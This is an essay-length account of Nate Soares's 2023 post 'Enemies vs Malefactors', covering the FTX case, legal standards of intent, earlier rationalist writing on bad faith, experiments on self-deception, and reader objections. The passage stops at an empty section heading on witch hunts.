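# Nate Soares's "Enemies vs Malefactors": responding to people who do harm without meaning to

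## Before the post: the collapse of FTX and earlier writing about intent

*Enemies vs Malefactors* is a short essay by Nate Soares about people who badly harm their own communities. He posted it on two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, on 28 February 2023. Soares argues that most such people have no explicit malicious intent, but that a community should still defend itself against them based on their pattern of harm. He calls someone with such a pattern a "malefactor" and reserves "enemy" for a person who consciously means harm, such as a wartime spy. One of the people he had in mind was the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Others later applied the distinction to other disputes, including arguments about AI companies, which Soares does not discuss in the essay.

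In February 2023 Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. He became its president later that year, and in 2025 he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. LessWrong is the forum of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason better. Much writing on AI risk first appears there. The Effective Altruism Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Many people belong to both communities.

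### Bankman-Fried and the question of sincerity

Bankman-Fried was EA's most famous donor. As a student he met William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and took up the idea of "earning to give", which means choosing a high-paying career in order to give the money away. He worked as a trader, founded the crypto trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and opened the exchange FTX in 2019. By 2022 he was funding EA projects through a charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised.

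On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda held a large amount of FTT, a token FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, which exposed a shortfall of about $8 billion in FTX's accounts. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

A few days later Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox with long-standing ties to EA, published an exchange of messages with Bankman-Fried. Piper asked whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front, and he agreed that a lot of it had. He said afterwards that he had not meant the messages for publication. Soares recalls that people responding to the interview argued over whether Bankman-Fried had used EA all along or had meant well and gone badly wrong. The answer seemed to matter for what EA should do next. If he had been a con man, the movement needed to get better at spotting con men, but if he had taken customers' money as a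 sincere believer, people in EA would face the more awkward question of what their own ideas and habits had contributed.

Soares wrote the post before Bankman-Fried's trial. In November 2023 a federal jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Larry Neumeister (2026) in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand.

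To convict someone of wire fraud, jurors have to find that the defendant knowingly took part in a scheme to get money or property by deception, and that he meant to deceive. They do not have to find that he wanted anyone to end up poorer. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal, among other things, that Kaplan had wrongly kept out evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would in time get their money back. The Second Circuit rejected this argument on 12 June 2026 in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges wrote that prosecutors "did not need to prove intent to cause economic loss". The fraud was complete once he moved customers' money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it.

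The judges relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision on federal fraud, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's account of the ruling. On this reading of the law, Bankman-Fried could be guilty even if he was right about FTX's finances. Molly White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, points out that some of FTX's investments turned out well, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic, and that they helped substantially in repaying customers.

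The verdict therefore settles only part of the EA dispute about Bankman-Fried. The jury found that he deliberately deceived people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he merely blundered into technical offenses. But he could have lied to his customers for the sake of a cause he believed in, and the jury did not have to decide whether he believed in effective altruism.

Bankman-Fried has continued to fight his conviction. A federal judge denied him a new trial in April 2026, and he applied for a presidential pardon in the week of the appeal ruling, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he petitioned the Supreme Court, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026), which cites CNN. Filing the petition did not change his conviction or sentence.

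### What the law means by a guilty mind

Soares mentions *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", as a sign of how much people care about intent: they care enough to write it into their criminal codes. The legal idea is finer-grained than the everyday contrast between malice and accident. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, has four levels. Here they are, with one house and one lodger throughout:

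- Purposely: the harm is the person's conscious goal. A man sets fire to the house in order to kill the lodger.
- Knowingly: the harm is not the goal, but the person is practically certain that it will follow. He burns the house for the insurance, aware that the lodger is asleep upstairs and cannot get out.
- Recklessly: the person sees a substantial and unjustified risk and ignores it. He lets off fireworks in the hallway, realizes that the house could catch fire, and carries on.
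- Negligently: the person does not notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. He goes to bed with a candle burning under the curtains and never gives it a thought.

If the lodger dies, the first two are murder under the Code, the third is usually manslaughter and the fourth is negligent homicide. There are also strict liability offenses, which require no guilty mind. In some states, a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a minor is guilty even if he honestly believed the buyer was an adult.

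Only the first level is malice in the ordinary sense, so criminal law punishes many people who wished nobody ill. People can usually meet the law's standard for a guilty mind without believing they did wrong. One reader of *Enemies vs Malefactors* gives the example of a company director who signs accounts knowing that they are false. That director has the required state of mind, and neither ignorance of the law nor a vital cause is a defense. Another reader adds that in a few areas with complicated rules, such as tax evasion and campaign finance, prosecutors may have to show that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal.

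Without a confession, prosecutors have to prove a person's state of mind from what he did. Jurors may infer that someone who points a gun and pulls the trigger meant to shoot, but evidence that he thought the gun was a toy can defeat that inference.

### Soares and Hoffman in 2017

Six years earlier Soares had come close to defending the opposite policy. *Assuming Positive Intent*, a post on his own blog, was addressed to friends who had begun to suspect one another of arguing in bad faith. He wrote that in small, high-trust communities almost everyone is almost always trying to do what they think is good. He considered being able to take this for granted a public good, which attacks on people's intentions destroyed. Some of his friends had hinted that actions with bad consequences are as bad as ill intent and deserve similar treatment. Soares called that "very wrong". He argued that two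 people can both learn from arguing about an error of judgment, but once one believes the other is an adversary, the conversation breaks down, often permanently.

He even proposed betting that he could take almost any conflict among rationalists or effective altruists, talk to each person involved, and write a summary of their intentions that the person would endorse and an impartial observer would find accurate and laudable.

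Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, replied that Soares had left out the most important case. Hoffman, a rationalist blogger, had been criticizing EA organizations for misleading publicity. He placed "following an incentive gradient that rewards distortions" between the conscious wish to deceive and the honest mistake. His example is a marketer who tests two versions of an advertisement, keeps the one that draws more customers, and never asks why it works. This procedure doesn't select for truth, and most possible claims are false, so the marketer will end up making false ones without deciding to lie. On this view, honesty is a constraint that somebody has to add, and saying that a person honestly intends to inform is a positive claim that could be wrong.

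Hoffman concludes that outsiders can judge an organization's public statements without knowing what anyone there privately thinks or intends. He reports that people often answered his criticisms by assuring him, in effect, that nobody had met in secret and decided to lie, which he considers beside the point. He also concludes that a community that waits for unambiguous proof of bad intent before defending itself will attract more of the behavior it fails to resist.

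Hoffman's opening argument is weaker. He reasons that people are quick to suspect bad faith, that humans should get social intuitions right, and that the burden of proof therefore lies with anyone who calls the suspicion excessive. A commenter pointed out that if trusting a swindler does far more harm than doubting an honest person, evolution could favor suspicion at, say, three times the true rate of bad actors. The instinct would then be useful even though it was wrong about most of the people it picked out. Hoffman answered that, in that case, a high share of false alarms would not show that people accuse each other too often. That is fair, but it means giving up the claim that the intuition is accurate.

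Hoffman's claim that mens rea "is not really a thing" drew the most resistance. Alexander Gordon-Brown objected that bad intent has a settled meaning, and that people need words for the salesman who knowingly sells a customer something useless. He added that stretching a term of strong condemnation to cover milder cases is a familiar rhetorical trick, though he did not think Hoffman had meant it as one. A commenter who had practiced criminal law defended the four levels and argued that actual intentions decide whether a discussion is worth continuing. Hoffman partly conceded, saying he regretted accepting a single scale from good faith to bad. He restated his position as a claim about standards. Because self-deception is common, he argued, the rules a community enforces in public have to be rules of conduct, based on what a reasonable person in that situation would have realized. This is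 close to the legal standard of negligence.

Soares held in both 2017 and 2023 that explicit malice is rare. In 2017 he took this as a reason to give people the benefit of the doubt, but by 2023 he took it as a reason not to make a community's defenses depend on finding malice. The two pieces of advice are partly compatible, because he had exempted criticism of "judgement, belief, or action" from the earlier warning. The bet looks weaker given his later view that harmful people tell themselves stories in which their conduct is justified. If he is right, many of them would happily endorse a flattering summary of their intentions, and an observer who heard only the summary might agree.

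### Davis's test

Hoffman left open how to tell a distorting strategy from a run of bad luck. In "Algorithmic Intent" (2020), Zack M. Davis, another writer on LessWrong, offered a way to do so. The essay distinguishes conscious intent, which a person would report on looking inward, from algorithmic intent, the purpose revealed by how the person's behavior responds when someone interferes with it. Davis called the idea "Hansonian", after the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that people hide many of their motives from themselves.

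Davis restated the test in a comment under *Enemies vs Malefactors*, saying that attributing algorithmic intent to someone means making a prediction. Mistakes that stop after a correction are probably honest, while those that continue and keep steering events in the same direction are probably intended in the sense that matters. Suppose a club's treasurer overstates an expense claim and a colleague points it out. If the next claims are accurate, the first was most likely a slip. If new errors keep appearing, each with its own innocent explanation and each in the treasurer's favor, the club can conclude that the treasurer's behavior serves to extract money, even if the treasurer sincerely believes otherwise.

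Davis had described the steering as something that benefits the actor. A reader asked whether the benefit was necessary, since people who throw tantrums at work seldom gain by it, yet talking to them rarely helps. Davis agreed that the steering was the important part, but argued that tantrums may benefit the person after all. Each outburst does the person some harm, but colleagues who have learned to expect outbursts will give way to avoid them. The benefit therefore comes from having a policy of throwing tantrums, and can't be seen by looking at a single one.

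The test is useful because the treasurer's colleagues don't have to read minds; they only have to speak up and watch what happens. But relying on behavior alone also limits the test. It needs repetition, and FTX's customers did not get a second round to see whether Bankman-Fried would change after being corrected. A calculating thief who stops as soon as someone notices will pass. Someone who simply cannot do the job will keep failing after every correction, and colleagues can distinguish that person from the treasurer only by checking whether the errors are scattered or consistently go one way.

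### Aella and Habryka

Davis later remarked that Soares's post restated ideas like these. Soares claims little originality and describes the post as partly "common wisdom", but he credits two other people. He says that his explicit articulation of the idea owes a large part to Aella, a blogger and survey researcher known for work on sex and relationships, and a smaller part to Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong. He credits Habryka in part for the idea that real people do not sort cleanly into the malicious and the negligent. He credits Aella for much of the practical conclusion, that communities have to build processes that can deal with bad actors who believe they are making good-faith efforts to live by the community's values. He does not name any piece of writing by either of them.

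## The argument of the post, step by step

Soares begins with the debate over whether Bankman-Fried was a con man or a sincere believer, and admits that he is exaggerating both theories. In the con man theory, Bankman-Fried was consciously plotting to take money from people he regarded as fools. In the sincere believer theory, he may have been ruthless with individuals, foolish about regulations and guilty of some technical crimes, but he never set out to commit fraud and did not see himself as exploiting anybody.

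Soares guesses that people care whether harm came from malice or folly because they deal with the two differently. Suppose a man loses a friend's savings in a business he believed in. The friend will be furious, but will probably hear him out, and may even lend him money again some day. If the friend learns that the business never existed, he will stop listening and start warning other people. The people around the man argue about what he was thinking because that determines how they will treat him.

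### Exploiters who believe their own stories

Soares's own theory is that "reality just doesn't cleanly classify into either maliciousness or negligence". He thinks that most people who in effect exploit a community never describe it that way, even to themselves, and instead tell themselves stories in which they are doing nothing wrong. Some of the stories are delusions. Others are sensible explanations that conflict with equally sensible ones the same person gives elsewhere. Soares offers no example, but a charity director might tell donors that she needs a high salary because good people are expensive, and tell her staff that their pay is low because the work is a calling. Donors and staff would notice the problem only if they told each other what she had said.

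Such a person may sincerely mean well, and may openly admit to certain faults and promise to work on them. Meanwhile, she drifts toward whatever the community has to offer and half-consciously adjusts her thinking to avoid raising suspicion.

Soares's reason, given in a parenthesis, is that minds are not very private, because people are good at inferring intent from subtle signals. Conscious schemers are therefore likely to give themselves away, so the people who get away with exploiting others will mostly be those who aren't consciously scheming. A commenter on the post described this as an evolutionary race in which one side gets better at reading intentions and the other hides its intentions by keeping them unconscious.

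Soares cites no research here, but the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested the idea in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel later developed it in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), where they argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a falsehood shows none of the signs of lying and is spared the mental effort of keeping two versions of the facts apart. If others discover the deception, they may also punish him less.

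Soares leaves out a point about punishment that is arguably a better reason for his policy than any he gives. If a group goes easy on people who meant well, someone about to take advantage of it benefits from sincerely believing they mean well. Its leniency therefore rewards self-deception, which makes exploiters hard to spot.

### Experiments on self-deception

Economists have tested parts of the theory. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), gave 288 people in Munich a short intelligence test. They then told only half of these people that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then stated privately how likely they thought they were to be among the top two in a random group of four, with payments that made honesty the best strategy. Since half of the participants finish in the top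 two, accurate beliefs would average about 50%. People who expected to have to persuade someone averaged 62.0%, and the others 57.8%.

That gap is small, and it loses statistical significance without the one member of the control group who put the chance at only 5%. But when Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated this part of the experiment with 400 new participants, they found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

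They also tested whether extra confidence made contestants more persuasive. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from a virtual urn. For someone in the top two, 15 of the 20 balls were black, and for everyone else only 5 were. A black ball was therefore good news, but the draw was partly luck, and that luck shifted contestants' confidence without changing anything else about them. Contestants then spoke a single sentence to each interviewer, giving their chance of being in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about a third of a point. Roughly half of the effect came through the number the contestant stated and the rest through manner. In some sessions the interviewers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies, but the random assignment went wrong, so it is hard to tell whether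 the tutorial protected them.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, studied how people come to believe the flattering version. Von Hippel was one of the four researchers, so this was not an independent test. They gave 600 Americans a general-knowledge quiz online. Half first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, then estimated their own scores, with a reward for accuracy. The other half made the estimate first. Relative to their real scores, the people who wrote the essay first gave estimates 0.82 of a question higher than those who estimated first.

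Some participants could also choose ten of their answers to check. The persuaders had correctly answered 80% of the questions they chose, compared with 67% for the others. In the online experiment, this difference arose mostly because people aiming for accuracy checked the questions they had found hard. But when Soldà and colleagues repeated this condition with 100 students in a laboratory, the persuaders did favor easy questions, and the results they saw were about 12 percentage points better than their scores on the whole quiz. This resembles what Soares describes, since a person can arrive at a comfortable belief just by choosing where to look. However, participants could also have picked easy questions deliberately, as material for the essay. Contrary to one prediction, being able to choose feedback did not clearly widen the gap in what people believed about their scores.

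Debating competitions are somewhat closer to community disputes than test scores are, because the participants argue about public questions. For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied 473 debaters at four international tournaments. The organizers assigned sides at random and gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare. After preparing but before anyone had spoken, debaters assigned to defend a motion rated factual claims in its favor about 7 points higher on a 100-point scale than debaters assigned to oppose it. They were also more confident in the motion, although a separate measure of their attitudes barely changed.

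In *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same data in several other ways, without recruiting new debaters, and the main result held up. The gap was still about 6 points when they allowed for what the debaters had believed before learning their side. The shift came almost entirely from people arguing for a motion.

It is less clear that these people were deceiving themselves. A debater who spends fifteen minutes collecting arguments for one side has seen mostly those arguments, and may change his mind for that reason alone. In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) pointed out that the self-deception explanation was popular but "empirically untested". They designed an experiment to separate the two possibilities. Some participants would be paid for persuading others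 about a social issue, and others only for summarizing one side's arguments. If summarizing shifts beliefs just as much, the wish to persuade isn't needed to explain the shift. They state their conclusion in the title of their later paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025).

Soares's argument holds under either explanation, because in both cases the person sincerely believes something convenient. The difference matters more to anyone who wants to correct that person. Someone who has only heard one side may respond to hearing the other, while someone who needs the belief to be convincing will probably resist.

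Together, the experiments make his mechanism believable. People's private beliefs quickly shift toward what it benefits them for others to believe. But the shifts are a few points on a 100-point scale, the participants had a few euros or a debate at stake, and most of the experiments concern competence. No participant had to convince himself that it was fine to spend a customer's deposit, and we can't infer from the experiments how many of the people who wreck communities are sincere.

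Soares's premise that people are good at reading intent has weaker support. Schwardmann and van der Weele note that laboratory subjects generally spot lies only slightly better than chance, but suspect that people do better in real life, with a spouse or a loan applicant. If conscious liars rarely give themselves away, they have less need to fool themselves first. Soares could then be underestimating how many deliberate schemers a community contains, because nobody has caught them.

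### A matter of degree

Soares admits that almost everyone fits a mild version of his description, following incentives without noticing and having some self-serving blind spot. He doesn't know how to make the description more precise. He thinks that in the cases that went badly wrong, the distortion was strong enough to produce warning signs that were obvious in hindsight. But he sees this as a difference of degree, and doubts that anyone who could hear people's private thoughts would find a sharp line between the people who do harm and the rest.

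This step relies heavily on the signs being "obvious in hindsight." After a disaster, people search the culprit's record and find inconsistent stories and broken promises, but they don't search the records of people who didn't cause one. To know whether the signs were useful warnings, someone would have to count how often they appear in both groups, and Soares has no such count.

Soares grants that deliberate enemies exist, such as a wartime spy who is consciously thinking about how to extract information from the person in front of him. But he doesn't think most bad actors in a community are like this. He bets that their actual thoughts are much messier and more sincere than the explanations people find comfortable afterwards, such as that someone was only there for access to vulnerable young partners or to clean up a reputation.

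This is the essay's central factual claim, and Soares offers it only as a bet. He writes that he has belonged to a community in this situation "a few times", and that in the two most dramatic cases people were split over whether the culprit meant harm. He names only Bankman-Fried. The evidence could not easily settle the question, because a skilled liar and a sincere self-deceiver look alike from outside, and Soares has no more access to their thoughts than anyone else.

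Soares also defines explicit malice very narrowly. His conscious exploiter thinks of his victims as fools and would announce his plan to the camera if there were one. Few people meet that description, and someone can lie knowingly without coming close to it. A fundraiser who invents a success story because he thinks the cause deserves the money believes his justification but knows the story is false. People in a community might reasonably want to distinguish him from a fundraiser who has talked himself into believing the story, but Soares's theory covers both without separating them.

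### The comparison with misleading news

Soares supports his case with an analogy from *The Media Very Rarely Lies*, a December 2022 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander argued that news outlets, including terrible ones, seldom make up facts. They mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out context. Readers sent him counterexamples, which he answered a week later in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying* (2022).

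One of the counterexamples was a story on the conspiracy site Infowars suggesting that nobody had died in the Sandy Hook school shooting. It cited a real FBI report that listed no murders in the town that year. The deaths were missing because state police had handled the case and the FBI had compiled its figures from local police reports. Another was a *New York Times* article about an Iraqi defector who described secret weapons sites before the 2003 invasion. Later reporting suggested that he was lying, but he existed and had made those claims, and government experts had told the paper that he seemed reliable. Alexander argues that neither outlet invented its material, however bad the result.

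Soares concludes that people who watch only for outright fabrication will miss most of the harm, because most misleading articles contain none. He adds that they will tend to see the same slanted article as an honest mistake when an ally writes it but as a lie when an opponent does, because people are readier to assume bad intentions in their opponents.

Soares thinks people should strengthen their defenses against bending the truth, and resist the temptation to call truth-benders liars so that they can use the stronger defenses they keep for liars. Truth-benders mostly don't lie, and their lies aren't necessarily what misleads people most. Similarly, a community should act on the harm a member does without convincing itself that the member was secretly a villain.

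Soares also allows for small offenses. A man who is currently single might tell his mother, who disapproves of blue-eyed partners, that he has stopped dating them. Soares thinks bending the truth like this differs from serious deception only in degree, but it doesn't call for a strong community response.

Alexander drew almost the opposite practical lesson from the same observation, in an argument against censorship. If bad outlets made things up, a censor could ban false statements more or less mechanically. Since they don't, the censor has to judge which true facts are important and which sources deserve trust, and Alexander calls such judgments "much dicier and more corruptible". A community that gives up the test of malice has a similar problem. Its members have to decide how much harm is too much and whose account of it to believe. They can favor their friends in those decisions as easily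 as they could when guessing at motives, so Soares's double standard would return.

Alexander's closing remark fits Soares's theme better than the argument about news does. He thinks people want bad people to be doing something fundamentally different from good people, so that anyone who avoids that one thing can feel safe. He also thinks conspiracy theorists are mostly reasoning under uncertainty and doing it terribly.

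### The recommendation and the two new words

In the summary at the top of the post, Soares writes that harmful people "often" lack explicit malice, and he recommends "focusing less on intent and more on patterns of harm". This is a more modest conclusion than "intent doesn't matter". He later claims that *most* bad actors lack explicit malice, but his recommendation only requires that such people be common.

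Soares proposes treating discussions of whether someone is malicious as "recreation", unless the person is documented to be a literal spy or traitor, or identifies as an enemy. He thinks that many very bad things require no malice, and that the main question for a community is what the person is likely to do next, though courts may care about a guilty mind after the fact.

Soares needs another premise to get from "rarely malicious" to "recreation". Suppose that 100 people have harmed a community, and that 5 of them are deliberate schemers. If nobody intervenes, 4 of the 5 schemers will do it again, and so will 30 of the other 95. Soares is right that a community that guards only against schemers will miss most of the repeat offenders, here 30 of 34. But a schemer is still more than twice as likely as anyone else to reoffend, 80% against 32%, so knowing that someone is a schemer helps the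 community predict whether they will do more harm. To dismiss the question of malice altogether, Soares would have to add that communities can seldom find out who is malicious, or that finding out takes more effort than it is worth. Both may well be true, but he doesn't argue for either.

The absence of malice should therefore not reassure anyone. If someone has repeatedly done harm while meaning well, their good intentions are no reason to expect them to behave better next time.

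Soares revives the old word "malefactor" for people who leave "a trail of misery in their wake", whether or not they intend it, though he doesn't love the name. He calls someone who explicitly means harm an "enemy", and a person can be both. A spy who has passed on secrets for years is both, while a spy on his first day is an enemy who has done no harm yet. The charity director with the two stories about pay could become a malefactor without ever being an enemy.

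His other coinage is "maleficence", for the malefactor's state of mind, which need not be malevolent. He writes that maleficence is what matters when communities or individuals deploy their defenses. He is therefore still concerned with mental states, but with what a person is disposed to do rather than what they consciously wish. Clumsiness works in a similar way: people infer it from broken plates and then keep the good china out of reach, without asking whether the clumsy person meant to break anything. However, Soares describes maleficence only through its results, so the term gives nobody a way to recognize it before the harm begins.

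In a status note above the essay, Soares mentions a "deeper point that I mostly failed to communicate", but he never says what it was. He most likely meant that there is no sharp line inside people's heads, since many readers would already have agreed that good intentions are no excuse.

Soares also says he doesn't really know how to deploy stronger defenses without "a bunch of collateral damage from false positives", meaning harmless people whom a community treats as harmful. He adds that stronger defenses might not even catch many more of the people who do harm. He doesn't say when bad results become a pattern, or who in a community should decide that they have.

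## Objections and amendments in the comments, 2023 to 2025

Most of the disagreement with Soares in the comments on *Enemies vs Malefactors* was about whether it is useful to find out what a harmful person was thinking, and about how communities would use his new terms. Hardly any commenters argued that good intentions excuse harm.

### Whether intent affects the remedy

On LessWrong, Richard Korzekwa agreed that the main question is what a person will do next, but thought it a mistake to dismiss mens rea entirely. He used to race bicycles with a rider who gained an advantage by doing very unsportsmanlike things. Once, when a competitor from another team shared some water with him, the rider threw the half-full bottle into a ditch. He nearly lost his place on the team, but the person deciding his case was so baffled that he talked to the rider first. The rider had not understood how badly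 he was violating the sport's norms. He seemed genuinely sorry and behaved much better afterwards.

Korzekwa doesn't excuse the man, whom he calls an asshole following clear incentives, but he thinks the behavior depended on the confusion. The team learned that a newcomer could get through most of a college season without fully understanding the norms, because the other riders had taken their friendly culture for granted and hadn't taught it.

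The rider fits Soares's description of a malefactor quite well, since he had a record of bad behavior that benefited him and a convenient blind spot. If the team had gone by the record alone, it would probably have expelled someone who only needed a talking-to. But the team needed to find out whether he would change, which is a different question from whether he was malicious.

On the EA Forum, Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member of the EA community, gave two reasons to care about intentions. If someone meant well and went wrong, other people can learn to avoid the same mistake, but they learn much less from someone who was bad from the start. Knowing someone's intentions also helps a community decide how to respond. A well-meaning person who shows warning signs may only be missing an important consideration, while someone with poor intentions "should probably just be kicked out". Kaufman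 added that people can't always tell what someone's intentions are, and that treating people as if they mean well while being firm about problems generally works.

Soares replied that he agreed. This is a concession, because a discussion that helps a community choose between advice and expulsion is more than recreation. Kaufman's first reason also becomes stronger if Soares is right that most people who do harm are fairly sincere, because most of their stories would then contain lessons for other sincere people.

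The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller offered one such lesson, that wealth, power and fame can corrupt people very quickly. He suggested that Bankman-Fried might have been a very different person, with different values and self-deceptions, when he had more than $20 billion than when he had less than $100,000. Miller wanted EA to be especially ready to use its defenses whenever a member suddenly becomes rich and famous. If he is right, people's earlier records are a poor guide just when they become able to do the most damage, and a community that waits for a pattern of harm will act too late. But Miller's approach puts every newly rich donor under suspicion, including the harmless ones.

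### People who do not change

Kaufman's advice works only if well-meaning people respond to help. One LessWrong commenter doubted that kind words could always give a well-intentioned person insight and let them change, and called this limit one of the saddest things about life. The commenter pointed to personality disorders, recalling without a citation that therapy helps something like 80% of people with borderline personality disorder who are not also narcissistic, but that treatment for narcissistic personality disorder succeeds far less often. The commenter also argued that someone who spends hundreds of hours making one person slightly less destructive could do much more good by spending them on almost anyone else.

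Another commenter described a colleague who kept hurting people while trying to help them become more rational. The colleague fixed each problem, then found a new way to hurt someone. The commenter preferred to be generous about first mistakes and to allow about two rounds of apology and repair. After the third, the commenter thought everyone should tell the person to give up the whole activity, since they can evidently keep inventing new mistakes.

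This rule covers a case that Davis's test for algorithmic intent handles badly, because the colleague accepted every correction. It also gives a rough answer to when bad results become a pattern, which Soares left open. But three is an arbitrary number, and far too high for serious violence.

A comment about abusive relationships gives the clearest example of the risk of waiting for proof of malice. The commenter claimed that most abusers have some good intent, and that they may truly love their partner but lack the skills for a healthy relationship, often because of trauma or mental illness. Online advice tends to describe the abuser as a scheming villain, so a woman who can see that her partner isn't one may conclude that the advice isn't meant for her, and stay. The commenter gave no evidence for "most", but the advice would fail this woman even if men like her partner were a minority.

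One commenter proposed telling the person about the harm and watching how they respond, a test much like Davis's. The commenter thought it mattered who delivered the message, because a proud narcissist is more likely to reject criticism openly if it comes from someone without power, and a cowardly offender is more likely to accept restrictions from someone who can ban people from events. Even if the person denies everything, they now know that others are watching.

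The same commenter listed reasons to keep quiet. Confronting someone might break a confidence, teach a predator what to hide, or provoke revenge against whoever complained. Some predators will accept the restrictions and then quietly leave, which presumably moves the problem to another community. An intelligent psychopath might respond to being confronted exactly as an innocent person would.

It would also be wrong to treat a bad response as a confession. The commenter thought a truly mature person might accept restrictions even while knowing he was innocent, because others have no way to check. But few people are that mature, and an innocent man who is furious about a false accusation could look a lot like the narcissist.

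### Incentives and evolution

An EA Forum commenter with the username "ao" pointed out that helping harmful people who mean well and expelling the rest also rewards self-deception. The commenter extended this point to other states of mind. If people with ADHD get more slack for missing deadlines, others have an incentive to convince themselves that they have it. In a related effect that doctors call "secondary gain", a patient may be unconsciously motivated to stay ill because, for example, a spouse has started doing more of the housework.

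The commenter concluded that making allowances involves trade-offs, not that communities should stop making them. Nobody can certify good intentions the way a doctor can certify ADHD for an employer. One way to limit the incentive is to be lenient about blame but strict about access. For example, a club can forgive a treasurer who sincerely lost track of the money and still give the checkbook to someone else.

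Soares supposes that people have special ways of dealing with malice and that conscious malice is rare. A LessWrong commenter found these claims hard to reconcile, since evolution should have made people good at working out who makes a bad ally. The commenter suggested that people may find it easier to band together and expel someone if they all believe he is evil, whether or not he is.

Another commenter saw no contradiction, given the evolutionary race between detecting intentions and hiding them. Another suggestion was that human intuitions suit small groups. Asking whether a stranger is really one of us might screen out much of the danger in a village, but a city has more niches for people who exploit others.

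The idea of an arms race fits Soares's theory, but it also gives people a reason to keep looking for malice. If conscious schemers are rare because people are good at spotting them, they may become more common once people stop looking. Soares could answer that a community that judges people by the harm they do would still expel the schemers. But it would expel them only after they had done some damage.

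### Mens rea and other cultures

One commenter objected to Soares's use of "mens rea", saying the term means only that someone intended to do the illegal act. That definition fits a director who knowingly signs false accounts, but it leaves out recklessness and negligence.

Another commenter took Soares to be proposing strict liability for toxic behavior, so that a community would not have to decide what the offender knew or intended. A third suggested borrowing the law's lower levels of culpability, calling harmful behavior "negligent" at first and "reckless" after some tipping point. A warning would be a natural tipping point, because someone whom the community has warned about a risk can no longer say he never noticed it.

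Also on LessWrong, a commenter answered Soares's remark about legal codes by saying that it is mostly Western culture that cares so much about intent. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) had tested a similar claim in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. They read short stories to 322 people in Los Angeles, the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa, and eight small-scale communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers. In the stories, someone hit a person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo, either on purpose or by accident. Other versions left out the intention and mentioned only a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the wrongdoer's reputation.

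Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one step harsher on a five-point scale were about 5 times as high when the person acted on purpose or with a motive. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning, and only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It made no significant overall difference among the Himba, herders in southern Africa, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where there are norms against speculating about other people's reasons.

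Participants also judged a man who hit someone for various reasons. Nearly everywhere, they largely excused him if he was defending himself or had to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes, such as trying to stop a fight that was only play, were good excuses in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. Sincerely believing that hitting a weak person was a good way to toughen him up did not help the man in any society. This result is closest to Soares's subject, since his malefactors typically think their actions are justified. Even people who care a lot about intent seem to give little credit for that kind of sincerity.

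The commenter was therefore about half right. Western participants gave intent the most weight, but people in every society judged an act less harshly when it was done for certain reasons. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), Barrett, the study's lead author, and Saxe warned against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about other people's minds. They argued that the situation and the purpose of the judgment matter more. American law, for instance, holds the owner of a wild animal liable for the injuries it causes, regardless of the owner's intent. In Madagascar, people who think incest brings disaster even if the couple didn't know they were related still distinguish between killing a neighbor's chicken by accident and on purpose.

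Barrett and Saxe find that intent tends to matter less when people want to compensate a victim or restore peace, and more when they want to express indignation. Soares is concerned with protecting people from future harm, and would have a community worry less about intent as a person's record of harm gets longer. Not all communities do this. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts ignore intent in accidents and first offenses, but turn serious or repeat offenders over to formal courts, which require evidence of intent.

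### Witch hunts and the word "malefactor"

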